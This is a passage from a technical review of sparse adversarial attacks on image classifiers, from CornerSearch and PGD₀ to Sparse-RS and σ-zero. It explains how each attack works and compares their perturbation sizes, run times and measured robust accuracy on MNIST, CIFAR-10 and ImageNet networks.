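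Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with earlier attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset, using the same type of network for both. The pixel counts are medians, and the times are averages per image. They did not report times for the saliency map attack.

| Attack | MNIST pixels | MNIST seconds | CIFAR-10 pixels | CIFAR-10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 46 | – | 47 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | 44 | 300 | 11 | 283 |
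| SparseFool | 12 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.0 |
| CornerSearch | 7 | 9.8 | 2 | 3.6 |

CornerSearch found the smallest perturbations on both datasets, though it failed on 2.6% of the MNIST images and 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 images because of its 50-pixel limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack did surprisingly poorly. Its mean on MNIST was 46 pixels in this test, while Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean of 8.5, using a different network and keeping the best result after attacking every wrong class. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the attack's performance depends heavily on how it is run, and that one paper's baseline may be a poor measure of what an older attack can do.

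On larger images, CornerSearch becomes very slow. Croce and Hein also ran it on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It needed a median of 50 pixels, half as many as SparseFool, but took 953 seconds per image instead of 17. Its first stage alone takes 401,408 passes. Croce and colleagues later found that their random search succeeded more often with far fewer passes.

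CornerSearch is imprecise partly because its search is limited and partly because it commits early to its lists. Croce and Hein point out that it can't get stuck the way a step-by-step search can, since each combination is independent of the last. But the lists come from the original image, and the attack never revises them. Features like u and v, which have no effect separately, would rank low and might never enter the draw. The attack also samples a smaller share of the possible combinations as it chooses more entries. With seven entries from a list of 100, it tries 1,000 of about 16 billion combinations. The median number of pixels was the same in ten repeated runs, so the random draws have little effect on the overall result, but this doesn't show how close that result is to the true minimum.

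### Projecting back to k pixels

The same paper introduced PGD₀, a fixed-budget attack that Croce and Hein recommend as a faster alternative. It adapts projected gradient descent, the standard method for L∞ attacks, by moving after each gradient step to the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

That nearest image is easy to find exactly, but keeping the k largest changes does not always produce it. Suppose a greyscale pixel at 0.9 has moved to 1.7 and another at 0.3 has moved to 0.8. The first change is larger (0.8 against 0.5), but clipping will cut the pixel back to 1. Keeping the first change therefore reduces the squared distance to the unprojected image by only 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15, while keeping the second reduces it by 0.5² = 0.25. With k = 1, the projection keeps the second change.

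After a short step, the projection usually undoes the change to a new pixel, as in the earlier example. When Croce and Hein trained networks with PGD₀, they used a very long step, with an L1 length of about 118 spread over the image.

"Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD₀ for 20 iterations from each of ten starting points, or about 200 forward and backward passes for each pixel budget k. This took 0.19 seconds on a CIFAR-10 image. PGD₀ was stronger than SparseFool on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stronger than CornerSearch on MNIST at budgets of four pixels or more.

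Those networks had no defences. Croce and Hein also tested five MNIST networks, four of them trained on adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 digits with up to 15 pixels changed.

| Training | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Against L∞ changes | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Against PGD₀ | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
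| Against sparse changes that are hard to see | 26.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

SparseFool makes the L∞-trained network look the most robust of the five, but CornerSearch fooled it on every digit. PGD₀ also failed badly on this network, which suggests that the network's gradients are misleading. CornerSearch isn't reliably better either, since PGD₀ was the stronger attack on the L2-trained network. The L2-trained network looks the most robust under CornerSearch, but the network trained against PGD₀ is slightly ahead when each is judged by the lowest figure in its row. That network resisted PGD₀ much better than it resisted CornerSearch, as expected given its training.

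PGD₀ works with the pixel limit directly and can replace pixels at every iteration. It is imprecise because it searches for only a few hundred steps and chooses pixels using only the gradient.

### Walking along the boundary

The Brendel and Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class, whereas all the gradient attacks described so far start at or near the original image. It has versions for L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

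In their experiments, an untargeted attack starts from the closest sample, by L2 distance, that the network classifies differently. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between this sample and the original image finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original.

Let x be the original image, z the current point, m the margin at z and b the gradient of the margin at z. For the L0 version, each step looks for the move δ that

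minimises ‖z + δ − x‖₀, subject to: every entry of z + δ stays between 0 and 1, m + b · δ = 0, and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r.

The attack minimises the number of features that still differ from the original. The second condition keeps the new point on the boundary, assuming that the boundary is flat nearby. The third limits the step length, because that assumption becomes less accurate further away. After each step, the attack recomputes the margin and gradient and solves the problem again.

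Without the limit on step length, this would be close to the linear problem that sorting solves. General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for the full problem, so Brendel and colleagues wrote their own. They report that their solver adds little runtime compared with ordinary gradient attacks, though in later timings the L0 version of their attack was among the slowest.

Starting from the far side of the decision boundary can reveal combinations of features that a search from the original image would miss. In the earlier network with u and v, suppose the starting sample has both at 1 and the five most useful other features at the extremes that most help the attack. The line back to the original crosses the boundary where u and v are each about 0.61. Their sum is above 1, so the hidden unit is active and the gradient shows that both features matter. The attack can then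 raise u and v to 1 and return the other five to their original values, leaving a solution that changes only two features.

Brendel and colleagues tested the L0 version of the Brendel and Bethge attack on five defended networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes, the median perturbation changed 7 of the 3,072 features, compared with 107 for the saliency map attack. On an MNIST network protected by defensive distillation, the median was 6 features, compared with 65 for the saliency map attack. SparseFool often failed on these networks, but Brendel and colleagues tried only one configuration of it. They didn't test Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, and neither they nor Croce and Hein compared the Brendel and Bethge attack with CornerSearch.

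The attack uses the L0 count itself rather than another norm, and it can restore a feature at one step and change it again later. It is imprecise because it follows a single path from its starting point and can stop at a perturbation that no short step improves.

Comparing the two papers suggests that this can matter a lot. On an MNIST network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes, Brendel and colleagues' attack changed a median of 56 pixels. Croce and Hein also tested an L∞-trained network from Madry and colleagues, and CornerSearch fooled it on all 500 digits by changing at most 15 pixels. The two papers may not have used exactly the same trained network, but if they did, the Brendel and Bethge attack typically changed at least 3.7 times as many pixels as necessary.

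## 2020 to 2022: fast gradient attacks and random search

Most of the attacks from 2020 to 2022 replace the repeated optimisations and exhaustive trials of the slow early attacks with steps that each take one forward pass and at most one backward pass. This makes them faster, but the gradient attacks choose their pixels less precisely, and the strongest attack of the period, a random search, doesn't look for the smallest perturbation.

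### A budget that shrinks and grows

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN. It works much like PGD₀, but it adjusts the budget during the run, which makes it a minimum-norm attack. The L0 version usually starts from the original image and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
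2. Update the budget. If the network misclassifies the image, shrink the budget by a fraction γ, and never let it exceed the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. If the network is still right, increase the budget by the fraction γ.
3. Change the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, by a step of L2 length α.
4. Keep the largest changes, as many as the budget allows, and set the rest to zero. Then clip every value to between 0 and 1.

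Before its first success, the attack sets the budget by estimating the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and the gradient. After that, the budget falls after each success and rises after each failure. For example, if the attack succeeds with 20 features while γ is 0.3, the next budget is 14. If 14 features aren't enough, the budget rises to about 18. Both γ and α shrink over the run, so these changes get smaller.

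Step 4 takes little compute, but it ranks features by how far they have moved, which is a poor guide to how useful they are. It also ranks them before clipping, a mistake that PGD₀'s exact projection avoids. Late in the run, when the steps are tiny, the attack mostly keeps the features it has already selected.

Pintor and colleagues compared the L0 version of FMN only with Brendel and Bethge's attack, on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. When they kept the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, the two attacks' median perturbations were within one feature of each other on six of the seven networks. On the seventh, an MNIST network, FMN needed 5 features and the other attack 94. With one configuration for all images, FMN did better on all seven networks. Its medians on the CIFAR-10 networks were 11, 17 and 16 features, against 28, 44 and 32 for the other attack. FMN also needed fewer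 queries to get close to its final result, 48 against 497 on one CIFAR-10 network.

Some of this gap may come from the set-up. Pintor and colleagues started Brendel and Bethge's attack from a random image of another class, while Brendel and colleagues had used the closest one. Pintor and colleagues also didn't test the L0 version of their own attack on ImageNet, where Cinà and colleagues later found it less precise than Brendel and Bethge's.

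Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) warn in *HO-FMN* that running attacks like this with default settings can make networks look more robust than they are. Their version of FMN lets the evaluator swap the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule, and tunes the settings automatically for each network. It covers L1, L2 and L∞, but not L0.

### Adjusting the penalty during the run

An attack can also penalise large perturbations instead of limiting them to a budget. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack does this by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss, but it repeats the whole optimisation for each weight it tries. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) updates the weight at every step. Matyasko and Chau describe their primal-dual attack as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce the weighted sum, using the smooth loss log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the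 margin. The other raises the weight on the loss while the network classifies the input correctly and lowers it once the network is wrong.

Since the L0 count has no useful gradient, the attack takes a gradient step on the loss alone and handles the count separately. If v is the perturbation after the gradient step, the attack replaces it with the u that minimises

‖u‖₀ + ‖u − v‖₂² / (2λ),

where a larger λ favours sparser perturbations. This problem splits into one decision per feature. Keeping a change vᵢ costs 1, and erasing it costs vᵢ²/(2λ), so the best choice is to erase every change smaller than √(2λ) and leave the others alone. With λ = 0.02, the threshold is 0.2.

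To count pixels, Matyasko and Chau erase a pixel's change if the largest of its three colour changes is below the threshold. This rule is slightly too strict. At a threshold of 0.2, it erases a pixel with three changes of 0.15, even though their combined L2 length of 0.26 is enough to justify keeping it.

The attack can also replace the count with a relaxed norm, the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ with p equal to 1/2, 2/3 or 1. A change from 0 to 1 adds 1 in every case. A change of 0.01 adds 1 to the L0 count, but 0.1 with p = 1/2, about 0.05 with p = 2/3, and 0.01 with p = 1. The smaller p is, the closer the sum comes to a count. For these values of p, the step after the gradient update still has an exact formula.

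Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Matyasko and Chau ran 500 steps from each of up to 100 random starting points, then refined the result for another 500 steps. With 100 starting points, robust accuracy averaged 25.0% over three CIFAR-10 networks and five budgets, compared with 30.5% for CornerSearch and 35.2% for PGD₀. Ten starting points gave 27.3% and took about an eighteenth of CornerSearch's time. However, CornerSearch was the strongest attack in four of the 15 CIFAR-10 settings, and in one of them it beat the 100-start version by 11.5 percentage points.

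### Adding features with random strengths

*Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA). Like the saliency map attack, VFGA adds one changed feature at a time and never undoes a change. At each step it ranks features by their gradient multiplied by the distance they can still move, the same ranking that solves the linear case. It then picks the best feature to raise and the best one to lower.

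The attack then tests real changes instead of relying on the gradient. For each of the two features, it draws ten random step sizes from a bell curve folded at zero, with a standard deviation equal to the feature's distance to its limit. About a third of the draws overshoot, and the attack clips those to the limit. Ten draws therefore include the limit about 98% of the time, along with several smaller changes. The attack keeps whichever of the 20 candidates lowers the true class's probability most.

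VFGA is fast because it evaluates all the candidates in one batch, but this takes memory. With 20 candidates per image, a graphics processor has to handle 640 altered copies to attack 32 images at once. Césaire and colleagues note that the speed depends on having enough memory, and Cinà and colleagues cite VFGA as an example of an attack whose time or memory requirements make it hard to use on large networks. The published pass count also understates the computation involved. On one CIFAR-10 network, Césaire and colleagues report an average of 99 passes per image and 17 changed features. But 17 steps with 20 candidates each require 340 evaluations, so the 99 passes can't include every candidate.

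On VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, VFGA changed a median of 43 features. SparseFool changed 164 and Brendel and Bethge's attack 25.

In *GreedyFool* (2020), Dong, Chen and colleagues use the gradient to choose positions to change, then add a pruning stage that drops the less important ones. A map from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, steers the initial choice towards places where changes are harder to see. In Césaire and colleagues' test on VGG-16, GreedyFool needed a median of 31 features. They left it out of their CIFAR-10 tests because they would have had to train a new generator for that dataset.

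### Swapping pixels at random

Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It is a fixed-budget attack that works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels, chosen at random. Change the same number of other pixels, also chosen at random, to random extreme colours.
3. Run a forward pass. If the margin has fallen, keep the new candidate. If not, return to the previous one.
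4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is wrong or the attack has used up its forward passes, usually 10,000.

The rule in step 3 is called greedy acceptance. To count features instead of pixels, the attack treats each colour value as a separate greyscale pixel.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at once as the run goes on, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. With a budget of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, it swaps four at a time for the first 50 passes, two at a time until pass 200, and then one at a time. With 150 pixels on ImageNet, it starts with about 22 at a time and ends with two. With fewer than ten pixels, rounding limits it to one at a time from the start. A search that swaps one pixel at a time can't find a pair of features like u and v unless it happens to start with one of them.

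Any set of 24 pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture allows 24 × 1,000 × 8 = 192,000 single swaps, far more than the attack can try. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with d features, each 0 or 1, to explain why the attack can still succeed. They ask how long a search that swaps one feature at a time takes to get all k changed features among the m most useful ones.

Suppose i of them already are. A random swap makes progress if it removes one of the other k − i and adds one of the m − i useful features not yet in the set. The probability of this is (k − i)(m − i) / (k(d − k)). Adding up the expected waiting times gives

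k(d − k) · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < k(d − k)(ln k + 2)/(m − k),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1. Take d = 150,528, the number of features in an ImageNet picture, with k = 50 and m = 5,000. The search then needs fewer than 9,000 queries on average to fill its budget with features from the top 3.3%. Measuring every feature's weight first would take about 150,000. The attack therefore works well when many different sets of pixels would fool the network, and it has no need to find the best one.

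### Results against gradient attacks

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS against gradient attacks on two ordinary ImageNet networks and on the two defended CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparison of pixels and features. The table shows error rates under attack, where a higher rate means a stronger attack. The attacks could change up to 50 features per image on ImageNet and 24 on CIFAR-10.

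| Attack | ImageNet, VGG | ImageNet, ResNet | CIFAR-10, L2-trained | CIFAR-10, L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 92.8% | 88.8% | 63.4% | 38.3% |
| Primal-dual | 89.6% | 87.2% | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| FMN | 83.8% | 77.6% | 52.9% | 28.2% |
| CornerSearch | 76.0% | 62.0% | 43.2% | 29.4% |
| VFGA | 58.8% | 55.2% | 40.5% | 27.5% |
| SparseFool | 43.6% | 42.0% | – | – |
| Elastic-net | 39.8% | 35.6% | – | – |

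With 50 pixels allowed instead of 50 features, Sparse-RS reached 98.2% and 95.8% on the ImageNet networks, and PGD₀ reached 87.0% and 81.2%.

The attacks did not get equal computation. Sparse-RS had 10,000 forward passes, while FMN and the primal-dual attack had 1,000 steps each, or 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per attack. Matyasko and Chau's own strongest configuration used about 50 times as many steps. But Sparse-RS rarely needed all 10,000 passes on ImageNet. When it could change 50 pixels, it fooled the VGG network on half of the images within 88 queries.

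On targeted attacks, however, the primal-dual attack did better than Sparse-RS. With 150 features allowed, it reached the chosen class on 92.8% of images for VGG and 94.2% for ResNet. Sparse-RS reached it on 90.8% and 80.0%, even with 100,000 forward passes against 10,000 primal-dual steps. This is probably because far fewer changes push an image towards one particular class than towards any wrong class, so random proposals fail more often and the gradient helps more. But when Croce and colleagues counted pixels instead of features, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of targeted attacks on VGG, compared with 62.8% for PGD₀.

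### How random search can beat gradients

Sparse-RS makes a complete colour change and measures the margin, whereas a gradient attack has to predict the effect of the change. Every Sparse-RS candidate also stays within the budget, so the attack needs no projection. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD₀'s weakness to the discrete structure of the set of allowed perturbations, which is poorly suited to continuous optimisation.

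Another of their comparisons suggests that testing many sets of pixels can be more effective than having an accurate gradient. They ran two versions of the saliency map attack on VGG with a budget of 50 pixels. The first used exact gradients and changed one pixel at a time until it reached the budget, which produced an error rate of 42.6%. The second could only estimate the gradient from class scores, but it tested a new set of pixels every ten queries and produced an error rate of 49.6%.

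A search without gradients also works where gradients are misleading or impractical to compute. For example, the MNIST classifiers ABS and Binary ABS run an optimisation for every prediction, and differentiating through it takes too much computation. Their designers had therefore tested L0 robustness with a gradient-free method, which produced error rates of 31% and 23% with 12 pixels changed. Sparse-RS raised these to 55% and 51%. Zhong and Liu later used Sparse-RS as the random search in sparse-AutoAttack.

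Sparse-RS works with a fixed budget, so an evaluator has to run it repeatedly to find the smallest budget that succeeds. Césaire and colleagues did this until it fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image, which took several hours, and several days on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they needed a budget of ten pixels, or 30 features. Sparse-RS changed 29.8 features per image on average, and VFGA only 17.0. But Sparse-RS uses its whole budget even on images where one pixel would be enough, so its average is a poor measure of what those images require. The hardest image gives a better comparison, and VFGA needed 285 features for it, while Sparse-RS never needed more than 30 on any image.

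### Can an L1 attack stand in for an L0 attack?

L1 attacks are easier to build than L0 attacks, and they tend to produce sparse perturbations. No feature can change by more than 1, so a perturbation of k features has an L1 length of at most k. If no perturbation of L1 length k or less fools a network, then no change to k features does either. The reverse does not hold, because an L1 length of 4 could come from four features changed by 1 each or 400 features changed by 0.01 each. A successful L1 attack therefore shows an L0 weakness only at the number of features it changed.

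The elastic-net attack, published in 2018, minimises a misclassification loss plus a mix of the perturbation's L1 length and squared L2 length. At each step it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets the smallest changes to zero. Matyasko and Chau describe it as repeating its optimisation for a series of penalty weights, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. They allowed it nine weights and up to 10,000 steps for each. In Croce and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it did worse than every L0 attack in the table, although they had tuned its L1 penalty for the task.

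L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2021, is a fixed-budget version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes. After each step it moves to the nearest perturbation that satisfies both the L1 limit and the limits on pixel values. This avoids the failure Modas saw when he clipped L1 perturbations. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) note that Croce and Hein designed L1-APGD to produce sparse perturbations but never checked their sparsity with an independent measure.

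Duhme and colleagues attacked nine network architectures on four datasets under Lp limits with p between 1 and 2. They used L1-APGD for p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for larger values. For each p, they set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Two measures of how unevenly a perturbation is spread over the image both peaked near p = 1.3, instead of rising steadily towards p = 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change of algorithm. On most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at p = 1.01, though the paper is inconsistent on this.

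The pixel counts are a more serious problem for using these attacks as a substitute. On adversarially trained networks, attacks with p near 1 changed almost the entire image. This doesn't support Duhme and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse attacks, because their attacks had no limit on the number of pixels and may have changed thousands where a few would have been enough.

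Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 limit but capped the change to each feature. They tested L1-APGD, the L1 version of FMN and a third attack, SLIDE, on six ordinary networks. In all 18 pairings of attack and network, a cap of 32/255 (about an eighth of the full range) or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. They estimated how many features the perturbation was spread across by dividing its squared L1 length by its squared L2 length, which gives n for n equal changes. At the selected caps, this number nearly tripled in the median case.

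The spreading was much greater on some networks. Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped L1-APGD perturbations of nearly equal L1 length on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The uncapped ones had an effective size of about 215 features and the capped ones about 1,770. An L1 attack can thus succeed about equally often with perturbations whose L0 counts would differ greatly.

Results on adversarially trained networks were less predictable. On an L∞-trained ImageNet network, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap on the change to a single feature, suggesting that it depended on a few large changes. On the same network, SLIDE kept all of its success when no feature could change by more than 4/255.

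## 2024 and 2025: a smooth substitute for the L0 count

L1 attacks are a poor substitute for L0 attacks because they can spread a perturbation over thousands of features. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues introduced σ-zero, an attack that replaces the L0 count with a smooth function. This function is much closer to a count than the L1 norm is, but still has a useful gradient. In their main tests, σ-zero took less than twice as long as the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), and its median perturbation was never larger than that of Brendel and Bethge's much slower attack.

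### A count with a gradient

For a perturbation δ, σ-zero replaces the L0 count with the surrogate

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where the sum runs over all features and σ is 0.001. An unchanged feature adds 0. A change of √σ, about 0.03, adds one half, and much larger changes add almost 1. The smaller σ is, the closer the sum comes to a true count.

The table shows this calculation for a perturbation of five features. The last column gives the slope, 2σδ/(δ² + σ)², which is how fast each term grows as the change grows.

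| Change | Adds to the L0 count | Adds to the surrogate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.286 | 20.4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2.36 | |

Gradient descent on this sum pushes the two small changes strongly towards zero and barely affects the large ones. The L1 norm instead pushes all changes towards zero equally, including the large ones that an L0 attack needs.

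However, the surrogate undercounts small changes. A change of 0.001 adds only about 0.001 to the sum, so a perturbation that changes 3,000 features by 0.001 each scores about 3, although its L0 count is 3,000. The surrogate's slope also shrinks as a change approaches zero, and gradient steps rarely land on exactly zero. An attack that only minimised the surrogate would therefore leave many tiny changes, each adding 1 to the L0 count. To avoid this, σ-zero also sets small changes to exactly zero.

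### How the attack runs

σ-zero minimises the sum of a misclassification loss and the surrogate divided by the number of features. The loss is

max(m, 0) + 1 while the network is right, and 0 once it is wrong,

where m is the margin. Since the divided surrogate is always below 1, any perturbation that fools the network scores better than any that doesn't, however many features it changes.

The attack ignores the jump of 1 when it computes gradients, so only max(m, 0) pushes the network toward a wrong answer. While the network is right, the margin's gradient almost always outweighs the surrogate's. On CIFAR-10, dividing the surrogate by 3,072 features reduces its slope at a change of 0.3 from 0.07 to about 0.00002. Once the network is wrong, max(m, 0) is flat and only the surrogate has a gradient, so the attack starts shrinking the perturbation. If it shrinks it too far, the network becomes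 right again and the margin's gradient returns. σ-zero therefore doesn't need a weight between its two goals, which Carlini and Wagner's attack had to search for on every image.

Starting from the original image, σ-zero repeats these steps, usually 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the divided surrogate.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, ignoring signs, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
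3. Move every feature against the gradient, multiplied by a step size η that starts at 1. Clip all values to between 0 and 1.
4. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
5. Reduce η. Then raise τ by 0.01 × η if the network is wrong, or lower it by the same amount if the network is right.
6. If the network is wrong and the perturbation has fewer features than any earlier success, save it.

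Suppose three features have values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and the margin's gradients for them are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If −0.5 is the largest gradient in the image by magnitude, step 2 scales the three gradients to −1, 0.8 and 0.2. Step 3 raises the first feature to 1 and lowers the second to 0, clipping both, and lowers the third to 0.3. The total changes are 0.9, −0.6 and −0.2, and step 4 deletes the third because its magnitude is below 0.3.

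PGD₀ often undoes a change to a new feature because a short step has barely moved it. σ-zero avoids this with its long first step, which can change a promising feature almost completely, but the gradient is less accurate over long steps. σ-zero also clips values before it deletes small changes, while FMN ranks the changes before clipping them.

Suppose that later in the run the network is wrong, the two remaining changes are 0.8 and 0.32, η is 0.1 and τ is 0.3. Only the surrogate has a nonzero gradient, and its slope is about 15 times steeper at 0.32 than at 0.8. Step 2 therefore reduces the smaller change by 0.1, to 0.22, and the larger one by less than 0.01. Step 4 then deletes the smaller change. If the network is still wrong, the attack now changes one fewer feature. If the network is right again, the margin's gradient dominates again and τ falls by about 0.001.

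When the attack shrinks a perturbation, it removes the smallest changes first, without checking how much each one contributes to the misclassification. Once η falls below τ, the attack also can't add new features to the perturbation unless τ falls below η again, because step 4 deletes any change that a single step can make. It would also miss the pair of features u and v from the earlier example, because both have a gradient of zero at the original image, so the attack never changes them.

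### Smaller perturbations in about a second

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks: two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. They used the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images for ImageNet, and gave each attack up to 1,000 steps. They ran σ-zero with the same settings on every network and the other attacks with their defaults. All the L0 counts are of features, not pixels.

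The table gives the median number of changed features and the average time per image for four of the networks, using the paper's labels. The ImageNet networks are I1, an ordinary ResNet-18, and I4, a transformer trained against L∞ changes. The CIFAR-10 networks are C1, trained against L∞ changes, and C3, trained against L1 changes.

| Attack | I1 | I4 | C1 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and Bethge | 7 (232 s) | 31 (178 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 34 (5.3 s) |
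| FMN | 12 (0.73 s) | 58 (4.3 s) | 26 (0.59 s) | 52 (0.24 s) |
| Voting Folded Gaussian | 14 (1.2 s) | 66 (34 s) | 24 (0.59 s) | 51 (0.32 s) |
| Elastic-net | 460 (4.1 s) | 572 (11 s) | 90 (1.9 s) | 800 (0.94 s) |
| σ-zero | 5 (1.18 s) | 23 (5.7 s) | 11 (0.73 s) | 32 (0.43 s) |

On I1, σ-zero was almost 200 times as fast as Brendel and Bethge's attack and still found smaller perturbations. It would take about 20 minutes to attack a thousand images. When allowed to change 24 features, it failed on 17.4% of the images, about 5 percentage points less than Brendel and Bethge's attack and 20 less than FMN.

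The two attacks made almost the same number of passes through the network, about 2,000 per image. Brendel and Bethge's attack must therefore have spent nearly all its extra time on something else, most likely the optimisation problem it solves at every step. That problem covers 150,528 features on ImageNet but only 3,072 on CIFAR-10, where σ-zero's speed advantage was much smaller, about 12 times on C3.

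The gain in precision also varied, and on C3 the main benefit was speed. The medians there were 32 and 34 features, and with 50 features allowed, σ-zero fooled the network on 73.0% of images, compared with 72.4% for Brendel and Bethge's attack.

The medians can hide differences between attacks because they include images that a network misclassified before any attack, which count as 0. On two of the ImageNet networks, both trained against L∞ changes, every attack had a median of 0. The success rates at a fixed number of features still differed between attacks on those networks.

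σ-zero's lead also depends on the length of the run. Cinà and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 steps instead of 1,000. On I1, σ-zero and Brendel and Bethge's attack both had a median of 10 features, though σ-zero took 0.13 seconds and the other attack 23. On six of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, Brendel and Bethge's attack fooled the network on more images with 24 features allowed. FMN suffered most from the shorter run: on C3 it fooled the network on only 43.9% of images, even with no limit on the number of features, while both of the other attacks reached 100%.

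### Failed starts and memory limits

In the table above, Brendel and Bethge's attack started from an image in the dataset that the network assigned to another class. Cinà and colleagues also ran the attack without giving it a starting image, and it often stopped early because it couldn't find one. On C1 it succeeded on 14.7% of images, even with no limit on how many features it could change, and that network misclassifies about 10% of CIFAR-10 images without any attack. On C3 it succeeded on 27.6%. It reached 100% on three of the other CIFAR-10 networks, so an evaluator who tested it on only one of those might not notice the problem.

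The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) was limited by memory instead. On C1, its batches of candidates took 11.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.5 for σ-zero. It needed more than the 40 gigabytes available on all six ImageNet networks, including I4, where σ-zero needed 3.2. The researchers therefore had to attack fewer images at a time, which partly explains why VFGA took 34 seconds per image on I4.

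### What one row means for measured robustness

The choice of attack can change how robust a network appears to be. With a budget of 24 features, FMN succeeded on 48.9% of images on C1 and σ-zero on 76.5%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore about 51% with FMN and 23% with σ-zero. The table gives the same calculation for the other attacks and for a budget of 50 features.

| Attack on C1 | Robust accuracy, 24 features | Robust accuracy, 50 features |
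|---|---|---|
| Brendel and Bethge, no adversarial start | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| FMN | 51.1% | 25.3% |
| VFGA | 48.9% | 24.6% |
| Brendel and Bethge, adversarial start | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| σ-zero | 23.5% | 4.6% |

C1 classifies 89.7% of the images correctly without an attack. Changing 50 of the 3,072 features, under 2%, is enough for σ-zero to fool it on nearly every image, though C1 would seem almost immune to sparse changes from the first row alone.

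A weak attack can also put networks in the wrong order. C9 and C10 are two more L∞-trained networks. Under FMN with 24 features allowed, C9 looks slightly more robust than C10, at 55.6% against 52.1%. Under σ-zero, C9 falls to 20.4% and C10 to 26.0%, so C10 is ahead.

Even σ-zero's figures are only upper limits on true robustness. On one of the MNIST digits pictured in the paper, σ-zero changed 7 pixels, while Sparse-RS fooled the same network by changing 4.

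### Which parts of the attack matter

To find out what makes σ-zero work, Cinà and colleagues ran versions with parts removed. The table gives median numbers of changed features on two networks. (The paper labels these C10 and C5, but the full attack's figures match those it reports elsewhere for C3 and C4, the two L1-trained networks.)

| Version | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
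| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalisation | 505 | 144 |
| No deletion of small changes | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without deletion, the attack changes nearly all of the 3,072 features, as would be expected when the smooth substitute undercounts tiny changes. Normalising the gradients roughly halves the size of the perturbations. Adjusting the threshold makes little difference with normalisation but a large difference without it.

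Cinà and colleagues conclude that all the non-trivial parts are essential, including the smooth count. Their experiment doesn't show that the smooth count is essential, because every version they tried includes it. For example, they never replaced it with an L1 penalty while keeping the normalisation and the deletion.

Another experiment suggests that the surrogate's exact shape matters little. On a CIFAR-10 network, they varied σ between 0.01 and 0.000001 and the starting threshold between 0 and 0.5, and the median stayed at 12 or 13 features. On I1 it stayed at 5 or 6. The formula for the slope may explain this. When a change δ is much larger than √σ, its slope is approximately 2σ/δ³. If the network is wrong, the whole gradient comes from the surrogate, and dividing by the largest entry cancels σ. With τ near 0.3, every change that survives step 4 is large enough for the approximation to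 hold. The surrogate then does little more than make the attack shrink the smallest remaining changes first.

### Against attacks with a fixed budget

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack, with the fixed-budget attacks PGD₀, Sparse-RS and two versions of Zhong and Liu's gradient-based Sparse-PGD. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a perturbation within the budget. The gradient attacks had 1,000 steps each, and Sparse-RS had 2,000 forward passes because it doesn't use backward passes.

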